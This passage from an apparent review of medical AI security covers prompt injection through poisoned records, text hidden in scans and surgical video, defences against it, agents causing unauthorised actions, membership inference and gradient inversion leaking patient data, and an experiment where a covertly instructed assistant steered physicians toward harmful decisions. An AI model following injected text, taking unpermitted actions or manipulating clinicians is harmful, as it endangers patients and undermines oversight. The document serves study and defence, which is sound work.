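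An obvious objection to the browser experiment is that code that can rewrite a patient's message can usually rewrite the answer on the screen too, so the attacker hardly needs to fool the model. An injection saves some work because the model will keep supporting the false advice in its usual style when the patient asks more questions, but an attacker could have another model write those replies.

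The objection is therefore mostly right about compromised browsers. It doesn't apply to an attacker who can only plant a document, because they control neither the question nor the screen. Lee and colleagues warn that patient records could carry the same kind of attack, but in their experiments they put the text in the user's messages. A model might give less weight to text in a document.

### When the hostile text is in a document

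Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested both routes in *MPIB*, using a benchmark of 9,697 items. Most are harmless or borderline questions that serve as a comparison, but 644 contain direct injections and 582 pair a clinical question with retrieved documents, at least one of them poisoned. A poisoned document might be a false update to a treatment guideline.

The researchers tested 13 open models, including general ones from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and medical ones such as MedGemma and Meditron. Another language model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Direct injections produced severely harmful answers, graded 3 or higher, in 64.2% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model. For poisoned documents, the range was 1.6% to 64.1%. When moderate harm also counted as success, poisoned documents succeeded at least 53.1% of the time against every model.

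These results suggest that attacks hidden in documents are less effective than attacks in the user's message, but still dangerous. The comparison is not exact, because the direct attacks used exam questions and the indirect ones used questions about research evidence. The grading model also produced unreadable output for about 27% of the attacked answers, and the benchmark counts those answers as unsafe, so the true rates may be lower. The totals imply that each model faced only 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks, so 1.6% is a single case.

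*MPIB* always gives the model the poisoned document. In a hospital, the search software would first have to select it from among many others:

P(harm) = P(document retrieved) × P(harm | document retrieved)

If the search returned a poisoned guideline for 5% of the relevant questions, and the model gave harmful advice in 40% of those cases, the attack would succeed 2% of the time. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) notes that earlier demonstrations often left out the search, and cites work in which end-to-end success rates were low. A letter filed in one patient's record is much more likely to reach the model, because an assistant that answers questions about that patient will probably load it.

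### Words inside medical images

A vision-language model can respond to words in a picture much as it responds to typed text. An attacker can exploit this without the gradients or substitute models that adversarial noise requires. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues made 594 such attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core.

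One study used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and photographs of skin. An instruction to overlook the disease was placed in the typed request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. The share of cancers missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Even without an attack, all four models missed too many cancers to be fit to diagnose the disease alone.

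A radiologist would notice large white letters across a scan, so the researchers also tried tiny text and text that was barely darker or lighter than its background. Both worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Hospitals often receive images from outside radiologists, sometimes on a disc, so an attacker could supply such an image without entering the hospital's network.

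In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues extended the test to 100 video clips of surgery and endoscopy. They gave four models eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Model | No attack | Injection in the typed request | On-screen text at the start only | On-screen text throughout |
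|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |

The attack could create false alarms and hide real problems. On ten clips without bleeding, adding text that said there was bleeding reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. On ten clips with bleeding, adding text that said there was none reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. Text that looked like ordinary device information fooled o4-mini-high as often as an obvious caption did, though it had much less effect on the Gemini models. Surgical screens and scans often carry genuine labels and measurements, so a hospital can't simply tell a model to ignore all text in an image.

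Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding. This raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The errors already appeared in the intermediate assessments, so a plausible explanation from the model is no evidence that its answer about the video is correct.

An attacker would most likely insert on-screen text through the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model. An attacker who controls that connection might also be able to replace the video, which limits how much they gain by inserting text.

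### Results on models from late 2026

Developers have made considerable progress against injected commands since those experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. The model also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

A failure rate of 0.21% still means about two successful attacks for every 1,000 hostile documents, and an attacker can try more than once. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had collected the attacks in the first half of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release, so attackers who study the new model may do better.

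Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Progress can depend on the test. Anthropic reported that the preceding model, Mythos 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model had become less effective at blocking injections and that its system card played this down.

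Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year were much more likely to succeed when repeated. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts.

Indirect attacks also remain harder to stop than direct ones in the developers' tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for GPT-5.6. *MPIB* found direct attacks harder to stop, perhaps because it measured harmful medical advice, while OpenAI's direct attacks are meant to override a rule.

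Gray Swan's scenarios involve coding, computer use and other software tools, and the attacker wants something plainly forbidden, such as stealing data or moving money. The note about the newborn contained no forbidden request. A model that is very good at refusing planted commands can still accept a false consensus statement, so the September scores give hospitals only indirect evidence about medical advice.

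### When the model can order, write or send

A bad summary does harm only if someone acts on it, and a clinician may catch the mistake first. If the assistant can write notes, it may copy a false claim from a hostile referral letter into the hospital's record, where doctors have less reason to doubt it and other models are less likely to flag it. If it can order tests or drugs, the patient may be affected before anyone reads the letter. If it can send messages, it could give the patient false advice directly.

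*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites benchmarks in which more than 60% of attacks succeeded against leading models with several software tools. It also cites success rates of 50% to 80% against coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. These results predate the September models and do not come from hospitals, but medical agents have the same basic design, in which they receive outside text and then choose which tool to use.

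Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction, in 18.8% of tests. Instructions about when to ask for the user's approval reduced this to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3.4% without those instructions and 3.0% with them.

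### Training, filters and checks against the patient's findings

One defence is to train the model to ignore injected text. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to produce injections during training, much as adversarial training produces altered images. Another defence is to filter the input, by rejecting a suspicious document or cutting out the suspicious part. Developers can also change the prompt, for example by adding a warning about untrusted text.

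Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defences of these kinds with one of their own. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against MDAgents on the exam questions, and the Llama system's accuracy without attacks.

| Defence | Attacks succeeding, Qwen | Attacks succeeding, Llama | Llama accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
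| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (rejects suspicious records) | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel (rejects suspicious records) | 18.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor (removes suspicious text) | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign (model trained to resist) | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

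Existing defences mostly look for commands. The best existing defence against each attack stopped both kinds of passage that gave orders, but the expert-consensus note still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. PromptArmor flagged none of the poisoned texts from *MPIB*, because they use persuasion rather than commands. Meta-SecAlign's poor result concerns one open model and doesn't show that training fails as a defence in general.

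The new defence starts from a useful observation. When a model had followed an injected passage, the researchers asked the same model to compare that passage with the patient's findings. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. The defence makes this comparison a separate step:

1. After the system gives its first answer, a small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
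2. A larger model decides whether any of the judgements supports the answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge.
4. The software removes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

In the newborn's case, the statement that a detectable viral load means high risk passed the check, but the consensus note failed, and MDAgents again recommended zidovudine. The separation stops the note from serving as evidence for itself. When the researchers instead checked judgements against the whole record, the consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases rather than 10%.

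The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records, but it also removes correct advice that the model can't confirm. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised MDAgents' accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. A specialist's letter is most valuable in such cases. The defence treats the findings as accurate, so it would not catch a forged laboratory value. The tests also used exam questions, which are shorter and tidier than real records.

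Simple defences can backfire. In *MPIB*, stricter developer instructions reduced the rate of severe harm from poisoned documents from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-72B, but raised the rate of moderate or severe harm from 57.8% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. A combination of filters reduced severe harm for Meditron-70B from 53.1% to 37.5%, but raised its refusals of harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%. Clusmann and colleagues found that instructions to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Neither those instructions nor a second model that checked the first one's answer protected the other three models.

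All these comparisons used attacks that did not change in response to the defence. Sakib and colleagues also tested their method against an adaptive attacker, which saw each answer and rewrote its text up to five times. On 100 cases with Qwen, this attacker succeeded 27% to 35% of the time, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. A success rate of about 30% is too high for a patient chatbot, because its user sees every answer and can adapt in the same way. Someone who plants a letter in another patient's record will rarely see the assistant's answers.

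### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

A hospital can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Goh and colleagues recommend least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the data and tools its task requires. A separate check should compare each action the assistant requests with a list of permitted ones before the request reaches another system. Ordinary software can run this check, so hostile text can't override it. OpenAI's approval instructions, by contrast, are part of the model's input and work only if the model follows them.

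An assistant can take a permitted action, such as ordering a blood test, for the wrong reason. A method called MELON looks for actions that came from a document. As Sakib and colleagues describe it, the method hides the user's task from the model and flags any action the model still tries to take. If an assistant requests a prescription without seeing the clinician's question, the request probably came from the text it retrieved.

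A stricter design divides the work between two models. The first receives the clinician's request and can use tools, but is never given the outside documents. The second reads the documents but has no tools, and can return only values in a fixed format, such as a date or a drug name from an approved list. Text in a referral letter therefore cannot start a new action, however it is worded.

The letter can still influence the values. If it gives a false dose, the second model may return that dose in the correct format, and the first model may put it in an order. *Why Trust Your Agent?* notes that injections can influence a model's decisions even when its output must follow a fixed format. The fixed format also rules out much of what makes a language model useful in medicine, such as weighing a specialist's argument about an unusual patient.

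These designs therefore protect against unauthorised actions better than against bad advice, which makes them well suited to jobs with few legitimate actions, such as booking appointments. For treatment decisions, hospitals still need a clinician's approval, as Goh and colleagues recommend. Their recommendation does not come from an experiment, and approval works only if the clinician has time to look at the original letter or test result instead of the assistant's summary.

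## How models leak patient data

An attacker can use a model's answers to learn about the patients in its training data without changing how the model behaves. Sharing a model instead of the records it was trained on therefore protects those patients less than it might seem.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given person's record was in its training data. Models tend to be slightly more confident about their training records than about new ones. A single score reveals little, because some X-rays are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. The attacker needs something to compare it with, and substitute models provide that. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, describes the usual method:

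1. The attacker collects records similar to the training data and trains several substitute models, each on a different part of the collection.
2. For each substitute, the attacker compares its confidence on the records it trained on with its confidence on the others.
3. The attacker trains a small classifier to tell these two groups of scores apart.
4. The attacker sends the patient's record to the real model and runs the classifier on the scores that come back.

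In a membership inference attack, the attacker must already have the patient's record, or much of it, and learns only whether the model was trained on it. This is usually harmless if the model was trained on a hospital's general population, but it reveals the diagnosis if the model was trained only on HIV patients. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Someone who has a person's blood results could use the model to learn that the person has cancer.

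One measure of success is the attacker's advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker mistakes for training records. Random guessing has an advantage of zero.

A simple attack guesses "member" whenever the model's diagnosis is correct. Its true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on training records, and its false-positive rate is the model's accuracy on new ones. If those are 95% and 85%, the attack's advantage is 0.10. A large gap between the two accuracies is the usual sign of overfitting, where the model has learned details of its training records that don't hold for other patients. Reducing overfitting therefore reduces this leak, but attacks that use the model's exact confidence can still succeed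 against some patients.

### A low average can hide a few exposed patients

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to individual patients in seven clinical datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then compared the confidence of the models that had trained on a record with the confidence of those that had not:

AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

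Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's confidence, measured as a logit, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92, so there is a 92% chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not.

Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but they succeeded almost perfectly against a few patients. In a set of skin photographs, the attacks didn't reach an AUC of 0.95 for any patient when the model was a small network, but they reached or exceeded it for about one in ten patients when the network was much larger. The larger network was also better at diagnosis.

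Unusual patients were often the most exposed. In emergency department records, patients with Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) were 2.26 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common. Small groups have few similar records, so each record probably affects the model more.

These audits gave the attacker a considerable advantage because the comparison models were trained on data from the same source. Knolle and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack on two public chest X-ray models, using a single ready-made comparison model trained on a different dataset and no graphics processor. The AUC was 0.61 for one model and 0.65 for the other. The non-members came from a different hospital than the members, so the attack may partly have detected differences between hospitals.

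Developers can sometimes reduce the risk without making diagnosis worse. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained classifiers on the features that the foundation model RAD-DINO computes from chest X-rays. Attacks reached an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier, compared with 0.907 against a small neural network. The linear classifier was no worse at diagnosis (0.772 compared with 0.766). Removing information about age, sex and race from the features did not reduce the leak. The attacks used comparison models trained on the same data, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

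### How much a positive result proves

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that researchers exaggerate the threat. Experiments usually make half the tested records members, whereas a real attacker might test many people of whom few are members. If p is the share who are members, the chance that a positive result is correct is

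p · TPR / ( p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Askari and Golnari's most vulnerable model had a TPR of 12.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. If 10% of the people tested were members, 93% of positive results would be correct. If 1% were members, only 56% would be.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 well-known membership inference attacks and found none that worked reliably and without heavy computation against an accurate model that wasn't seriously overfitted. They also argue that an attacker can't be sure a matching record belongs to the target if the training data cover only part of a population, and learns nothing new by confirming that the target is in the data if they cover everyone.

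The paradox is less convincing for a model trained only on HIV patients, because membership reveals a diagnosis even if the data don't include every HIV patient. Two people are also unlikely to have identical X-rays or sets of blood results. Knolle and colleagues' later study also took steps against overfitting and still found highly exposed patients. Membership inference probably poses little risk to the average patient in a large, mixed dataset, but the risk may be serious for a patient with an unusual record in a disease-specific one.

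### Rebuilding an image from a shared update

In federated learning, each hospital keeps its images and sends only updates, but it computes those updates from the images. Take a logistic classifier that also adds a constant, b, to its logit. For one image with correct label y and score s, the gradient is (s − y) · xⱼ for the weight of pixel j, and s − y for b. Suppose the image shows a nodule, so y = 1, and the score is 0.88. The gradient for b is −0.12. If the gradient for one pixel's weight is −0.06, that pixel's brightness must be

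−0.06 / −0.12 = 0.5

Anyone who receives the update can repeat this for every pixel and recover the whole X-ray.

The same division works on a deeper network if every unit in its first layer has a separate weight for each pixel and a constant like b. It usually fails if the first layer is convolutional, which means that it applies the same few weights all over the image, or if the update averages many images. In those cases, the attacker starts with an arbitrary image x′ and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the received gradient, g:

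minimise over x′: ‖ ∇_w loss( f(x′; w), y ) − g ‖²

Many different images may fit almost equally well. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes how to narrow the search to images that a generator trained on public data can produce. The result will probably look realistic, but some of the anatomy may come from the generator rather than the patient.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous gradient inversion is. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, treat it as a critical problem for hospitals and test a defence on several kinds of medical image. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that reconstruction "appears improbable" in modern systems built for performance, even from an update based on one image. That conclusion assumes a server that inspects the updates but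 otherwise follows the rules. A dishonest server could change the model's design to make images easier to recover. Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning also does not protect the finished model against membership inference.

### Language models that repeat patients' notes

A language model can memorise passages of its training text. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies a standard test for this to patient records. The test gives the model the beginning of a training record and checks whether the model produces the rest exactly when it always chooses the most probable next token.

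In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. This raised its diagnostic accuracy from 48.6% to 54.8%. Given the beginnings of those records, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. In a related model, memorisation had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Stopping training before the model overfits is therefore not enough to prevent memorisation.

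An attacker who has the beginning of a note already knows a lot about the patient. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients and tested what attackers who knew less could learn from it. Public details such as age, occupation and marital status revealed almost nothing about sensitive diagnoses.

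When the prompt contained the details on an appointment reminder (the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and clinic), the model copied at least one passage of 30 or more tokens from the patient's notes in 95.9% of attempts. Mentions of HIV in its output distinguished patients with the diagnosis from those without it with an AUC of 0.82, which was 0.32 higher than for similar patients outside the training data. For abortion, the AUC was 0.91.

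A relative or a member of the billing staff could plausibly know those appointment details. The model was less realistic, because its training notes still contained names, every patient in them had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the researchers had not trained it further to act as an assistant. About 36% of the copied text was standard template wording, which reveals little about a patient.

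Results for coded records are more reassuring. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on diagnosis, medication and laboratory codes. They found no significant sign that the model revealed whether a patient's record was in its training data, and a patient's age alone did not reveal sensitive diagnoses. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells, but a doctor might suspect HIV from the same count, so the prediction isn't evidence of a leak.

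Removing names before training reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them all. Li and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 pieces of identifying information that their detection tool had missed. Developers can plant random sequences in the training data and later test whether the model can complete them. Nobody could guess such a sequence, so a correct completion is strong evidence of memorisation.

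### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one record. Training involves chance, so either set could produce many different models. The training method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(model in S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S | D′)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

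Suppose ε = 1 and the attacker starts out 50% sure that a patient's record was in the training data. The odds are 1 to 1, and nothing about the model can multiply them by more than e, or 2.72. The attacker's certainty can therefore reach at most

2.72 / (1 + 2.72) = 73%

With differential privacy at ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 10% sure that a patient's record was in the training data can become at most 23% sure. This limit applies to any attack on the model, including future ones. At ε = 8, however, an attacker who starts out 50% sure could in theory become 99.97% sure, so the guarantee is almost worthless, although actual attacks may fall far short of that.

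To achieve this, the training program computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length, C. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C before changing the weights. Shortening the gradients limits each record's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. In practice, the guarantee usually also allows a small extra probability, δ, so the 73% limit is slightly too low.

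The guarantee often covers a single record, but patients may have several. If a patient has five X-rays, an ε of 1 per record becomes as much as 5 for the patient, and the limit rises from 73% to 99.3%. Knolle and colleagues found that some patients' risk exceeded the single-record limit at ε = 1. They recommend applying the guarantee to all of a patient's records together.

### The cost in accuracy

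No single figure applies to how much this protection reduces accuracy. Knolle and colleagues cite research in which strong guarantees reduced performance only slightly, but Jebreel and colleagues warn that even a 1% loss can have serious consequences in health care. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found that the kind of data used in pretraining affected the balance between privacy and performance more than the training method did.

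Private training tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups. Suppose each image can move a weight by at most C, and the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of C. In a batch with 400 images of a common disease and two of a rare one, the common disease can move a weight by up to 400C, but the rare one by only 2C, which the noise could easily hide. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) cites several studies in which private training reduced accuracy more for minority groups. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) notes that most fairness studies in medicine tested only one level of privacy, so little is known about how these losses grow as protection gets stronger.

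The patients who most need protection from membership inference may therefore lose the most accuracy. Physics World (2026) reports that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools. Many of them may do better to start with a simpler classifier or tighter control over who can query the model.

### Is stealing the database a bigger threat?

For diagnostic classifiers, ordinary data theft is clearly a greater danger than attacks on the model. A thief who copies a hospital's database gets every patient's name, diagnoses and notes, and exposed imaging servers alone have held millions of personal records. Membership inference only estimates whether a record the attacker already has was in the model's training data. The evidence for attacks on these models comes from researchers' experiments rather than actual crimes.

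The comparison is less clear for a language model trained on clinical notes. Once people have downloaded the model, the hospital can't recall it, whereas it can disconnect an exposed database. The likely attackers also differ. For example, a former partner who wants to know about an abortion may not know how to break into a hospital network, but could prompt the model with details from an appointment reminder.

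Lack of expertise may not stop such people for long. In Eniolade's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their security audits of small clinical models. The audits, which included membership inference with substitute models, cost a total of $12 for Claude and $8 for GPT-4.1. A hospital should still secure its database first, but also test any language model trained on patient notes before releasing it.

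### When privacy hinders the search for poisoned data

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can help people who poison training data, because HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may restrict audits across institutions and comparisons between patients. In their scenario, patients are paid to report scripted symptoms. Each visit looks normal by itself, so an investigator would have to compare records from many clinics to notice the script.

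The argument is plausible, but it rests on analysis and hypothetical cases, not on a real audit that the law prevented. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for auditing and fraud detection, so investigating is probably hardest when the evidence is spread across several institutions. Caution or a missing data-sharing agreement may obstruct an investigation as much as the law does.

Differential privacy can obstruct security audits. An auditor who finds a batch of forged images could use membership inference to check whether a supplier's model had trained on them, but differential privacy is designed to make that check fail. It does limit the influence of a single poisoned record. For 250 records at ε = 1, however, the limit becomes a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to guarantee anything.

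Hospitals can avoid part of the conflict between protecting patients' privacy and tracing suspicious records by replacing names with codes and letting a separate auditor keep the key that links the two. The auditor could then find which clinic or account added a suspicious record without showing patients' identities to the model's developers.

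## Whether clinicians notice a compromised system

Apart from data theft, the attacks described so far usually harm a patient only if a clinician accepts a wrong result. People commonly offer the reassurance that a clinician will catch the error. The American College of Radiology has said that radiologists "will have a key role in the supervision of AI to ensure patient safety" (quoted in Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*). Some laws also require human oversight. Hudes writes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that medical AI is deployed on the assumption that a physician will catch its mistakes.

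### What a reviewer needs

A clinician can catch a manipulated answer only if they have evidence that the attacker hasn't altered, time to look at it, the expertise to interpret it, and a reason to doubt the software.

If an attacker adds adversarial noise to an image or plants a note, the doctor can still check the image or the original test results, but a forged scan may leave nothing reliable to check. Some hospitals may also have fewer people who could dispute the model's output. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an arrangement in which AI replaces one of the two radiologists who would otherwise read each mammogram.

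Checking everything carefully takes a lot of time. Two extra minutes on each of the 93,326 X-rays in the LungIMPACT trial would add about 3,100 hours of reading time. Clinicians may also lose expertise. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely.

A doctor who has seen a diagnostic system give 500 correct results will probably trust the next one. That is reasonable if errors are accidental, but a model with a backdoor can be correct on every scan except those that contain the trigger.

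### 225 physicians and a hostile assistant

In October 2026, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI is working against them (*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*). They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all working in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nerve conditions.

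The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases with help from a conversational AI. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options (the aligned condition) and one to steer them towards harmful options (the adversarial condition). Experts had decided by consensus which options were correct and which were harmful. The experiment was randomised, and the physicians did not know about the two conditions.

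| | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decision points the researchers had targeted. The remaining decisions were neither correct nor harmful. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and the other 49 reported something unusual. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

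These were prepared cases with no patients at risk, so some physicians may have taken less care than they would at work. On a ward, they could also have examined the patient, repeated a test or asked a colleague. But doctors on a ward are often tired and interrupted.

Nobody had warned the physicians that the AI might be compromised, and a warning might have made them more careful. But a hospital usually can't warn its staff about an attack it hasn't discovered, so this part of the experiment is fairly realistic. The experiment is weaker evidence of how doctors would behave once the hospital suspected a problem.

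The experiment compared hostile advice with good advice but did not include a comparison with physicians working alone. Without AI, physicians would probably have made harmful choices more than 2% of the time and correct ones less than 83% of the time. The adversarial AI therefore probably did less damage, relative to having no AI, than the differences in the table would imply.

The experiment also gave the attacker control of the model's instructions for the whole conversation. A malicious supplier could do that, and so could an intruder who edits the hospital's standing instructions to its assistant. Someone who plants one letter in a patient's record has less control.

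### Automation bias in image reading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. People who read medical images should be well placed to resist it, because they can look at the images themselves.

The problem is older than today's AI. Bernstein and colleagues cite an early study of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software missed a cancer, readers using the software recognised the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

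*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies, including the American College of Radiology, refer to a mammography study with this result and warn that automation bias can weaken human oversight.

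In a 2023 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In the others, the researchers supplied fake AI results, 12 of which were wrong. Four of the wrong results were "normal" for X-rays that showed cancer. The radiologists failed to recommend follow-up for 2.7% of those cancers without AI, but for 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the results. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each session produced 20 readings of those four X-rays.

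More recent work in pathology found a smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments the experts abandoned a correct judgement because of a wrong suggestion. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

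The 7% is not directly comparable with the 49% of Barrit and colleagues. An ordinary AI is often right, and a doctor whose first estimate was wrong has no correct judgement for it to overturn. The adversarial assistant, by contrast, was set up to cause harm at every targeted decision.

Experience seems to help more with images than it did in the neurocritical cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery's wall, on 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI reported a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false AI finding. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

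One possible explanation is that an expert can check a mark on a scan against the anatomy underneath it, whereas a conversational model also generates arguments and can respond to objections. In addition, all the physicians in the neurocritical experiment were working in their own field, so their relevant experience may have varied too little for an effect to show.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

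A hospital could require clinicians to record their own answer before the software shows its result. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's results at once, and others only after recording a provisional answer.

When the AI reported a finding, radiologists who saw its results immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own answer first. For findings whose correct answers were most reliable, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are small for a study of 19 people. Answering first took no longer overall, perhaps because the radiologists rarely reconsidered; they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers.

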